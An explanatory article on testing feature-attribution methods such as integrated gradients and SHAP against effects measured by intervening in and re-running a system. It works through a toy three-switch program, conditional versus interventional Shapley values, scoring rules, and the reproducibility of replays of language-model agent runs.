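# Testing explanation methods against the measured effects of interventions in a running system

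## What it means to check an explanation by changing the system

An explanation method is a procedure that takes one outcome of a computation and lists what produced it. The computation may be an image classifier, a database, a video game or a language model working through a task, and the list may contain pixels, configuration settings, steps or internal components. Most methods score each item by how much it contributed to the outcome, and this set of scores is called an *attribution*. Engineers use attributions to debug programs and trained models, and a doctor can use an attribution over an X-ray to find the region behind a diagnosis.

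Attributions are easy to produce but hard to check. Different methods often give different scores for the same outcome, and for an ordinary trained model nobody knows the correct scores. In some systems, though, an engineer can restore an earlier state, change one thing and run the system again. An attribution implies a prediction about what that change will do, so the engineer can test the prediction against the measured effect.

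### Four ways to score the inputs

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of an image classifier's score for a class, say "dog", with respect to every pixel. The sizes of these derivatives, drawn as a picture, form a *saliency map*. A tiny change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot.

In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a method called *occlusion* in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. Unlike a saliency map, occlusion changes the image and measures the effect on the classifier's output.

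Derivatives describe only the immediate neighbourhood of an input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this goes wrong in a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so a saliency map gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only input there is. Their own method, *integrated gradients*, compares the input $x$ with a *baseline* $x'$ that stands for absence (for photographs, a black image) and adds up the derivatives along the straight line between the two:

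$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

*SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), comes from game theory. It treats the features of an input as players who share a payoff and scores each feature by its *Shapley value*, which is the change in output when the feature joins the others, averaged over all orders in which they can join. With $n$ features there are $n!$ orders, so in practice programs estimate the average from a sample.

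### Disagreement, and no answer to settle it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. The team then ran six methods on models for four datasets and found that the amount of disagreement depended heavily on what the methods were scoring. On photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (a saliency map averaged over noisy copies of the image) had a correlation of 0.001, about what two random rankings would give. The rankings from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input, and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, had a correlation of 0.90 on photographs, but these methods scored whole patches of the image instead of pixels. *On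 the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a comparison on radar images of floods, describes the same kind of disagreement within a single method when its user changes a setting such as the baseline.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When participants gave reasons, they cited three that involve no test against the model: a method's theory or how recent it was (33% of the time), a match with their own intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

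Part of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from how they define credit. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked out this example, call preferring one result "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, arguing that when two methods differ, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed because it amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers.

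People act on the scores that explanations assign. An engineer who reads that a setting caused most of a delay will switch the setting off, and the delay will then shrink or it won't. That outcome is hard to find out. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) describe a paradox in which judging an explanation takes precise knowledge of how the model behaves, but people ask for explanations because they lack that knowledge.

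### Why a log is not enough

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and at a cancer centre, which prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Suppose an auditor has a log of every image and its score, and the stamped images have higher scores. The auditor can't tell from this difference whether the network reads the stamp or responds only to tumours, which are more common among the cancer centre's patients. The auditor could compare only healthy patients, but the two hospitals may also differ in scanner, exposure and patients' age, and the comparison can account only for differences that somebody recorded.

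Erasing the stamp from one image and running the network again avoids all of this. If the score doesn't change, the stamp made no difference to the score for that image. But someone has to suspect the stamp before they can test it this way, and as Zhou and colleagues point out, nobody can foresee every artefact in a dataset. Attribution methods can sensibly be used to identify the stamp as a candidate for someone to test.

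Erasing the stamp is an *intervention*, written $do(X := x)$, which sets one part of a system to a chosen value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. The log gives $E[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome over the cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$. The edit gives the outcome under $do(X := x)$, and the two can differ by any amount. The same contrast appears in work on language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses a series of actions. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) singles out a debugging method called DoVer because it tests edits to an agent's messages or plans instead of relying on hypotheses drawn from logs alone.

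The *factual run* is the run that happened and whose outcome someone wants to explain. A *re-run* starts from a restored earlier state of the system, with one thing changed. The *interventional effect* is the difference in outcome between the factual run and the re-run, or between two interventions. Mahale (2026) explains in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* why to keep the factual run: "an effect is a contrast against something that happened". The *oracle* is the procedure whose answer counts as correct when someone scores an explanation. A *testbed* is a system built or instrumented to allow interventions and re-runs.

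### A program with three switches

A made-up program, which comes from no published study, is small enough to show all of this at once. It has three switches, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each on (1) or off (0), and they add a delay of

$$Y = 4a + 6\,(b \text{ or } c)$$

milliseconds. One can think of $b$ and $c$ as two logging options, either of which forces the program to write to disk. The write takes 6 milliseconds and happens once, however many of the two options are on. In the factual run all three switches are on and the delay is 10 milliseconds. There are only eight possible states, so an engineer can run every one.

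| Switches on | Delay Y (ms) | Change from the factual run (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −10 |
| a | 4 | −6 |
| b | 6 | −4 |
| c | 6 | −4 |
| a, b | 10 | 0 |
| a, c | 10 | 0 |
| b, c | 6 | −4 |
| a, b, c | 10 | (factual run) |

Switching off $a$ alone reduces the delay by 4 milliseconds. Switching off either $b$ or $c$ alone changes nothing, because the other still forces the write. The three separate removals therefore account for only 4 of the 10 milliseconds. The other 6 disappear only when $b$ and $c$ are both switched off, which leaves the state with $a$ alone. This is called *overdetermination*, where two causes are present and each alone would have produced the outcome.

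The zeros for $b$ and $c$ are exact, because the program has no noise and every re-run would give zero again. It would still be odd to tell the engineer that the logging options have nothing to do with the delay. Zhou and colleagues use this case to criticize tests that delete features one after another and watch the output. When the output is an OR of two active inputs, such a test wrongly rates whichever input is deleted first as useless.

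### Three places to get a right answer

Without the table, an evaluator needs another source for the correct scores. The easiest to obtain is human annotation. People draw a box around the object in a photograph, and a method does well if its high scores fall inside the box. But the box records what a person would look at, which may differ from what the model uses. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf under the insect. An evaluator using the box would count that as an error, yet the classifier may well have learnt that this butterfly sits on leaves. A doctor and a network can likewise reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. Agreement with people shows that an explanation is plausible, as Zhou and colleagues say, but doesn't show whether it is faithful to the model.

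The experimenter can also build the data or the system so that the correct answer follows from the design. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into pictures of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. When the pasted objects were removed, the object classifier's accuracy fell to 9.7%, which is chance level for ten classes, while the scene classifier did no worse. A sound explanation method should therefore assign a pasted dog more importance in the object classifier than in the scene classifier. The design does not determine how much importance the dog should get in either one.

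Zhou and colleagues used a stricter version of this test. They randomly reassigned the labels of bird photographs so that the birds no longer predicted the labels, then altered the images in one class, for example by adding a watermark. A classifier that scores far above chance must therefore be using the alteration. Of 100 classifiers, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and for those a correct attribution should lie almost entirely inside the altered region. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, but when the region covered 40% of the image, an average of 69% of its attribution scores fell there, compared with the 40% expected from random placement.

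Construction can also fail, usually because the designer controlled the data but only assumed what the model would learn from it. In an earlier benchmark, dogs and birds had perfectly distinctive backgrounds. A model could classify the images from the background alone, so the benchmark used the background as the right answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it also did well from the animal alone, so success with the background alone didn't establish the background as the right answer.

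The remaining source is measured intervention, as in the table of switches. It works on the system as it stands, so it requires no guess about what the model has learnt. It is poorly suited to images, because a photograph with a grey square added may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A fall in the score may then reflect the strangeness of the picture rather than the loss of the pixels underneath. Cai and colleagues give this as the standing objection to deletion tests. A configuration switch doesn't have this problem, because "off" is a state the program's developers intended.

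Another advantage of software is that an engineer can use a snapshot of memory and files to return it to the same moment as many times as needed, which is impossible with a patient or a road accident. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which studies how much each step of an agent's run contributed to the result, restored the earlier part of a run for 20,538 replays and found no divergence from the original. Restoration is not always this exact, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* is entirely about which reconstructed states of an agent's run are fit for later analysis. Some systems also behave randomly after the point of change, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) runs an agent forward many times after each intervention and compares the distributions of outcomes. It first checked this method on artificial structures with known causes.

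### An exact effect can be the wrong standard

Suppose the measured effects are exact, and an explanation method returns 4, 3 and 3 for the switches $a$, $b$ and $c$. The removals in the table gave 4, 0 and 0, so by that measure the method is wrong about two of the three switches. An engineer who may turn off only one switch should prefer 4, 0, 0. But someone who has to divide the 10 milliseconds among the people responsible for the switches needs numbers that add up to 10, so 4, 3, 3 is a reasonable answer for that purpose and 4, 0, 0 is a bad one.

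The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ behaves the same way. Setting either input to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so the removal effects are 1 and 1. Integrated gradients gave 1 and 0, and the Shapley values were one half each. Both results differ from the measured effects, but this doesn't refute either method, because neither is meant to predict the effect of removing a single input.

In a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), the evaluator deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image, retrains the model and measures how far accuracy falls. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random deletion. Cai and colleagues trace this largely to the test itself. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels leaves those with strongly negative scores, which often lie on the object and let the retrained model recognize it. When they instead deleted the pixels with the largest absolute scores,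 in an example using integrated gradients with 90% of the pixels deleted, accuracy was 6% lower than with random deletion. ROAR's accuracy figures were correct, but they reflect whether a method finds every pixel that could help with the task, while an attribution concerns the pixels that the original model used.

When an agent acts in several steps, it can be unclear which step to blame for the outcome. Mahale simulated a four-step chain in which one step retrieves a value and the last step acts on it, following the retrieved value nine times in ten. A rule that picks the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero chose the acting step in all 60 runs. A rule that picks the step with the largest effect, measured by re-running the chain with the original run's random draws, chose the retrieval step in 52 of them. Mahale doesn't count either answer as a mistake, because the retrieval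 made the difference to the outcome, which then became inevitable at the acting step. The chain is artificial and the paper is a single-author draft, but if two defensible rules disagree on a four-step chain, there is little reason to expect them to agree on much longer ones.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses of failed agent runs by replaying the run with a change. It credits a diagnosis that leads to an effective intervention, but acknowledges that the intervention may not coincide with the earliest cause of the failure. Suppose an agent misreads a price at step 2, and a check at step 9 would have caught the error. A diagnosis that leads to the check can earn full credit, even though an engineer who wants the agent to stop misreading prices still has to find step 2.

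## Which effect to compare with, and how to compute the score

The table of eight states fully describes the delay of the three-switch program, but it doesn't determine one correct attribution. Switching the options off one at a time gave 4, 0 and 0 milliseconds. An engineer could just as well start with everything off and switch the options on one at a time, which would give different but equally exact numbers.

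### Three exact answers for one program

Let $D$ be the set of all three switches and $v(S)$ the delay when only the switches in $S$ are on. Here $v(D) = 10$ and $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The *single-removal effect* of switch $i$ is $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$, the delay that disappears when an engineer turns off $i$ and leaves the rest on. The *single-addition effect* of $i$ is $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, the delay that appears when $i$ is the only switch on. The single-addition effect of $b$ is 6, because one logging option is enough to force the write to disk.

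The Shapley value averages over everything in between. With $n$ switches it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the switches in $S$ come before $i$. With three switches, it equals 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ holds one switch and 1/3 when it holds two. Switch $b$ adds 6 milliseconds when $S$ is empty or $\{a\}$, and 0 when $S$ is $\{c\}$ or $\{a, c\}$, so it gets $\tfrac13 \cdot 6 + \tfrac16 \cdot 6 + 0 + 0 = 3$. Switch $c$ also gets 3, and $a$ gets 4 because it always adds 4.

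| True effect (ms) | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Single addition | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual delay of 10 milliseconds. Switch $a$ has the largest effect in two rows and the smallest in the row for single additions, although its own number is 4 throughout.

All of the disagreement comes from $b$ and $c$, because either alone would have forced the write. Removing only one of them leaves the write in place, so single removals don't measure its effect at all. Adding each one separately triggers the write both times, so its effect is counted twice.

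If the program wrote to disk only when both logging options were on, the delay would be $4a + 6\,(b \text{ and } c)$. The removal effects would become 4, 6 and 6, and the addition effects 4, 0 and 0, but the Shapley values would still be 4, 3 and 3. So an engineer with only the Shapley values can't tell whether turning off one logging option will save 6 milliseconds or nothing. How often causes interact in either of these ways depends on the system and has to be measured.

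Many explanation methods differ mainly in which of these rows they estimate. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to measure, and how to summarize the results. Occlusion, for example, reports single removals. All three rows in the table give zero to a switch that never changes anything and equal scores to switches that are interchangeable. Only the Shapley value always divides up the whole outcome. The other two rows do not, and neither does the *Banzhaf value*, a plain average of a switch's effect over all subsets of the others. In the toy program, the Banzhaf values are also 4, 3 and 3. With a third logging option, they would be 1.5 for each option, compared with Shapley values of 2, leaving 1.5 of the 6 milliseconds unassigned.

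The rows also require different numbers of runs. With twenty switches, measuring all the removals takes twenty extra runs, and measuring all the additions takes another twenty. An exact Shapley calculation without shortcuts requires running every subset, or 1,048,576 runs.

### Setting a feature or learning its value

An engineer can set the three switches in any combination. The features in a dataset usually come correlated, and then even $v(S)$ is open to dispute. SHAP explains how far a model's output $f(x)$ lies from its average output, so it has to assign some value to the features outside $S$. There are two main ways to do this:

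$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The *interventional* and *conditional* versions both keep the features in $S$ at $x_S$, their values in the case being explained, and average over random values for the rest. The interventional version draws the rest without regard to $x_S$, while the conditional version draws them from cases that share the values $x_S$. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) writes the interventional version with $do(X_S = x_S)$ because it sets the features in $S$ instead of observing them. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

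A model that ignores one of its inputs shows how much they can differ. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and suppose that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data and that both are $1$ or $-1$ equally often, so each has mean 0. We want to explain the output at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, which is 1.

| Features kept at 1 | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
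| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

The columns differ only in the row for $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves the average output at 0. But if we learn that $x_2$ is 1, we know that $x_1$ is 1 too, so the expected output is 1. The conditional column has the same pattern as the two logging options, where either one is enough and the other adds nothing.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this example, with zeros and ones, to argue against the conditional version. They treat a program's inputs as causes of its output, and they distinguish the value fed into the program from the property of the world that it records. Changing an input then requires no theory of how income affects debt or age affects income. They also explain why the conditional version gives half the credit to an input the model doesn't use, even though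 Shapley values are supposed to give zero to anything that makes no difference. That rule applies to the function $v$, and the conditional $v$ depends on $x_2$ even though $f$ doesn't.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) instead defines $v(S)$ as the conditional expectation of the prediction given the features in $S$, which is the best guess at the prediction for someone who knows only those features. Lundberg and Lee had defined it the same way for SHAP. On this view, KernelSHAP is an approximation that breaks down when features are correlated, because it draws the missing features independently.

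In each team's experiments, the other team's preferred method did worse. Aas and colleagues simulated data, computed the true conditional Shapley values and measured each method's average error against them. In one setup, with ten skewed features and a piecewise constant model, KernelSHAP's average error was 1.182 and their best conditional method's was 0.199. Janzing and colleagues used linear functions and took the correct score of feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, the feature's coefficient times its difference from its mean. KernelSHAP came closer to this score than the software from Aas and colleagues.

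The results reversed because the two experiments used different standards. Janzing and colleagues scored against $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, which for a linear function is exactly the interventional Shapley value, however correlated the features are. Aas and colleagues scored against conditional Shapley values. Apart from estimation error, the choice of standard decided which method would win, so neither experiment is evidence about which standard to use, and that choice has to rest on the arguments for each.

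The main argument against the interventional version is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. Filling in the row for $x_2$ in the table above requires running the model on $x_1 = -1$ together with $x_2 = 1$, which never occurs in the data. This is harmless for $f = x_1$, but a trained model may behave arbitrarily on such inputs. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) makes this objection and adds that the interventional version inflates the importance of correlated variables. It also reports that recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models, default to the interventional version. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard in the field, so usage hasn't converged.

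*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right version depends on the application: someone who wants to know what the program would output if an input were different needs interventional scores, and someone who wants to know what a feature's value reveals about the output needs conditional ones. In the copied-feature example, a second model, $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, gives the same output as $f$ on every case in the data. Its interventional scores are 0 and 1, the reverse of those for $f$, but its conditional scores are still ½ and ½, so conditional scores can't be used to distinguish the two models.

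Retraining can turn one such model into the other. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that importance rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. They argue that conditional scores don't remove the problem when the correlated features have equal causal effects. Averaging over many retrained models makes the ranking stable, but interchangeable features are then tied. A testbed therefore needs to score an attribution against the exact model it explains, since a retrained copy with the same accuracy may have different true effects.

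*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) describes another version, in which setting the features in $S$ can change the features outside $S$ along known causal links. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then setting $x_2$ to 1 makes $x_1$ equal to 1, and $x_2$ earns half the credit. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ instead, $x_2$ earns none.

Re-running the system with one setting changed is an intervention, so it can check interventional scores directly. If an evaluator uses it to check conditional scores, the ½ for $x_2$ will count as an error, because changing $x_2$ does not affect the output. But the ½ is an error only if the reader takes it as a prediction of what changing $x_2$ would do.

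### Turning the comparison into a number

Suppose an evaluator has settled on the true effects $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and wants to score an attribution $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$. The *top-k hit rate* is the share of the $k$ largest true effects that are also among the $k$ highest scores:

$$H_k = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(\phi) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(t)|}{k}$$

It suits an engineer who will look at only the first few items on a list. It ignores the size of the scores, so 4, 3, 3 and 100, 1, 1 do equally well with $k = 1$.

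*Rank correlation* uses the whole order. One common form, Kendall's tau, checks for every pair of causes whether the attribution and the true effects put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{sign}(\phi_i - \phi_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(t_i - t_j)$$

A rank correlation runs from $-1$ for a reversed order to 1 for the same order, and it does not depend on the sizes of the effects. Swapping the two largest causes lowers it no more than swapping the two smallest, although an engineer would rarely weigh those mistakes equally.

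*Effect-size error* compares the numbers themselves, usually as a mean absolute error:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |\phi_j - t_j|$$

This is the strictest rule, and it makes sense only if the scores are in the same units as the outcome. Because it is an average, it doesn't show whether the error comes from one badly wrong score or is spread across all of them.

Scoring 4, 3, 3 against each row of true effects gives the following.

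| Score of the attribution (4, 3, 3) | Against removals (4, 0, 0) | Against additions (4, 6, 6) | Against Shapley values (4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 hit rate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mean absolute error (ms) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Error if every score were 0 (ms) | 1.33 | 5.33 | 3.33 |

The ranking rules can't distinguish the removal effects from the Shapley values, because $a$ comes first and the other two are tied in both. The mean absolute error distinguishes them but gives the removal effects and the addition effects the same score, 2.

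Two other rules need only the delays in the table of states, so they come out the same whichever row of effects the evaluator prefers. *Agreement of sums* measures the gap between the total of the scores and the total outcome:

$$G = \Bigl|\sum_j \phi_j - \bigl(v(D) - v(\emptyset)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

The gap is zero for 4, 3, 3. It is also zero for 0, 0, 10, which is wrong about every switch, and it is 6 for the correct removal effects. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is correct, and a large gap counts against only those attributions that are meant to divide up the whole outcome.

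The remaining rule ignores the scores and looks at which causes the explanation named. If $S$ is the named set, the *repair share* is the fraction of the outcome that disappears when an engineer repairs everything in it:

$$R(S) = \frac{v(D) - v(D \setminus S)}{v(D) - v(\emptyset)}$$

Naming $a$ scores 0.4, naming $b$ scores 0, and naming $b$ and $c$ together scores 0.6. This rule is close to what a user of the explanation wants, but naming every switch always scores 1, so the rule needs a limit on the size of the set or a penalty for each repair. *Explaining by Removing* describes a method with such a penalty, called Meaningful Perturbations, which chooses the set $S$ that minimizes $v(D \setminus S) + \lambda |S|$. In the toy program, this method chooses all three switches when the penalty is 1 millisecond per repair, and only $a$ when it is 3.5 milliseconds.

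Repair share can also be low when the scores are correct. An engineer who may repair two switches and chooses them by exact Shapley value will pick $a$ and one of the logging options. This pair's repair share is 0.4, slightly below the 0.47 average for a random pair. The best pair is $b$ and $c$.

### Baselines, ties, signs and scales

None of these numbers means much without a baseline. A random ranking has an expected top-$k$ hit rate of $k/n$, which is 10% for the top ten of a hundred settings but 67% for the top two of three switches. Its expected rank correlation is zero. For effect-size error, a natural baseline is an attribution that gives every cause a score of 0. The last row of the table shows that this empty explanation beats 4, 3, 3 when the standard is single removal, and loses to it badly when the standard is single addition, although 4, 3, 3 has an error of 2 in both cases.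 Aas and colleagues build the comparison into a *skill score*:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MAE}(\text{method})}{\mathrm{MAE}(\text{reference})}$$

The skill score is 1 for a perfect method, 0 for one that only matches the reference, and negative for a worse one. They used the original KernelSHAP as the reference. If the reference is instead the all-zero attribution, the attribution (4, 3, 3) has a skill of −0.5 when scored against removals, 0.63 against additions and 1 against Shapley values.

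Ties are a problem mostly at zero, because in many systems most candidate causes have no effect. If only three of a hundred settings matter, the "true" top ten includes seven arbitrary settings with no effect, and a method loses points for not ranking the same seven there. It is better to score the three that matter and separately measure how much credit the method gave to the others. Tied pairs also lower Kendall's tau in the form above, so 4, 3, 3 gets only 0.67 against itself. The tau-b variant corrects for ties and would give 1, −1 and 1 across the table.

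Some causes reduce the outcome, and repairing one of those makes things worse. An evaluator who ranks scores by absolute size won't notice if a method gets the direction wrong. Such a mistake can be large, as Aas and colleagues show with a model that predicts mortgage default. For one customer, their conditional method found that a group of features raised the predicted risk more than any other group, while KernelSHAP found that the same group lowered it the most. The true values for that model are unknown, but no reader could act on both results. Sign therefore needs a separate check, such as the share of causes with a real effect whose scores have the correct sign.

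Scores may also be on different scales. An attribution of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has an error of 3 milliseconds against the Shapley values, although it divides the delay in the right proportions. Evaluators usually correct for this by dividing each score by the sum of the absolute scores, on both sides of the comparison. But an attribution of 40, 30 and 30 then also has zero error, so the evaluator can no longer check whether the method got the size of the effect right.

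### Fixing the effect before scoring

An evaluator who chooses among three exact standards and several scoring rules after seeing the results can make 4, 3, 3 look perfect or worse than useless. The evaluator should therefore choose the effect beforehand, based on the kind of claim being tested. Single-removal effects are the right comparison for a forecast of how much delay turning off one setting would remove, and Shapley values are right for a division of the whole delay. If an explanation only names a few things to repair, the evaluator should test them as a set, using repair share at a fixed set size.

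Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, run a benchmark that follows this order. They declare in advance that the target is each action's Shapley share of the joint effect of three actions. They then simulate people with six background characteristics, for whom each action may be on or off, using an outcome equation in which actions interact in pairs. Because they wrote the equation, they can compute the expected outcome for all eight combinations of actions exactly, for every simulated person. For a person whose six characteristics are all zero, their main scenario reduces to

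$$E[Y] = A_1 + 0.35A_2 + 0.55A_3 + 0.90A_1A_2 - 0.75A_2A_3$$

and the three kinds of true effect follow by the same arithmetic as for the switches.

| True effect | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 1.90 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 2.20 |
| Single addition | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.90 |
| Shapley value | 1.45 | 0.425 | 0.175 | 2.05 |

Action 3 has the second-largest effect on its own, but removing it while the other two are on would raise the outcome. The choice of which effect to compare with therefore changes the sign of Action 3's effect as well as the ranking of the actions.

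The methods under test worked from a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, without access to the equation. The forest was trained to predict the outcome using data from 2,200 simulated people, and the team repeated this with eight random seeds. One method computed Shapley values from the forest's predictions for all eight combinations, and another changed one action at a time. With each method's scores converted to shares that sum to one, the mean absolute error was 0.107 for the Shapley method and 0.173 for the one-at-a-time method. This gap grew to 0.091 in a separate run with stronger interactions and disappeared when there were no interactions.

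Part of this advantage was guaranteed, because the standard was the Shapley value and only one of the two methods is designed to estimate it. The run without interactions is a useful control because all three kinds of effect are equal there, so both methods have the same target, and neither scores better. The measured advantage also depends on the scoring rule. By top-1 hit rate, the Shapley method found the most important action for 80.3% of people and the one-at-a-time method for 77.5%, with overlapping intervals, so an evaluator who reported only that rate would have seen little difference.

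## When a re-run of the system gives the true effect

Georgiades and Varnava could compute every true effect because they wrote the outcome equation. Nobody has such an equation for a web shop or a language-model agent, so true effects there must come from re-runs. The difference between a re-run and the factual run is the effect of the change only if six conditions hold.

| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
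| The engineer restores the whole state | A re-run with no change reproduces the factual run |
| Random draws are the same, or the engineer averages over them | Unchanged re-runs match the factual run exactly, or match its range of outcomes |
| Only the named thing changes | A placebo that goes through the same procedure has no effect of its own |
| The system is defined for the changed state | Normal use could lead to that state |
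| Later parts of the system may respond | The system runs live after the change |
| A rule measures the outcome | The rule passes a known success and fails a known failure |

### Restoring the whole state

Suppose the disk write in the three-switch program creates a log file, and the program skips the write if the file already exists. If an engineer turns off switch $a$ after the factual run and runs the program again without deleting the file, the delay will be 0 instead of 10 milliseconds, and the engineer will attribute all 10 milliseconds to $a$. The true removal effect is 4 milliseconds. A re-run with all three switches on would have exposed the mistake by taking 4 milliseconds instead of 10.

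In agent systems, leftover state is harder to spot. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* measures how well researchers can restore old runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, music and payment apps in which agents complete tasks by writing code. For each of the 71 failed runs in an archive of 147, the study started a fresh copy of AppWorld and reran the agent's recorded code. No language model was involved, so the agent could not cause any differences. A run qualified if two separate replays each reproduced the printed output, the recorded changes to all 12 databases, and the grader's verdict with its counts of passed and failed tests.

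The researchers tried this with the settings declared in the archive, including the random seed, and again with the random number generator reset before every interaction. Replaying twice under each of these two conditions made 284 replays in total.

| What had to match | Runs that qualified, declared settings | Runs that qualified, generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, databases and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
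| Databases and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the 26-run gap in the top row came from differences in printed text. Under the declared settings, 25 replays printed a different expiry time for a login token. Of these, 24 still ended with the right databases and verdict, and the other timed out. A recorded program ignores a changed expiry time, but a live agent would read it and might act on it. In four more runs the databases differed, including the phone app's messages and password-reset codes, but the verdict was the same, so an evaluator who compares only verdicts would accept all four.

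Even the strictest comparison did not check all of the system's state. One run passed it under both settings, and the researchers then sent the same password-reset request to both restored copies. The copies gave the same response but stored different data, because their random number generators had reached different positions. The difference disappeared when the researchers set both generators to the same position.

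Login tokens caused a more serious difference. The agent had logged in 20 times in the same run. Under the declared settings it received 20 different tokens, but with the generator reset each time it received the same token at every login. The researchers added a short program that logs out and then tries to use the first token. In one copy the token still worked and the program created a new playlist record, and in the other the app rejected it. An engineer measuring the effect of logging out would have got a different answer from each copy, although both had passed every check.

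Runs with more logins or interactions also qualified less often. Under the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login qualified, but only 1 of the 30 with more logins did. Only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions qualified. A benchmark limited to reproducible runs may therefore contain mostly short, simple ones. The study did not measure whether this changes which debugging method scores best.

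### Random draws after the restore

An unchanged re-run has to match the original run, and agreement among restored copies isn't enough. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) took snapshots of 24 states in an agent benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. They continued from each state with a fixed procedure that follows the known solution, again without a language model. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when the tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

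A program takes its random numbers from a long sequence fixed by the seed. The original run had used part of that sequence by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot did not record how much, so every copy started again from the beginning. When the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched the original at both failure rates. The final grade never differed in these tests, so comparing grades alone would have missed the problem.

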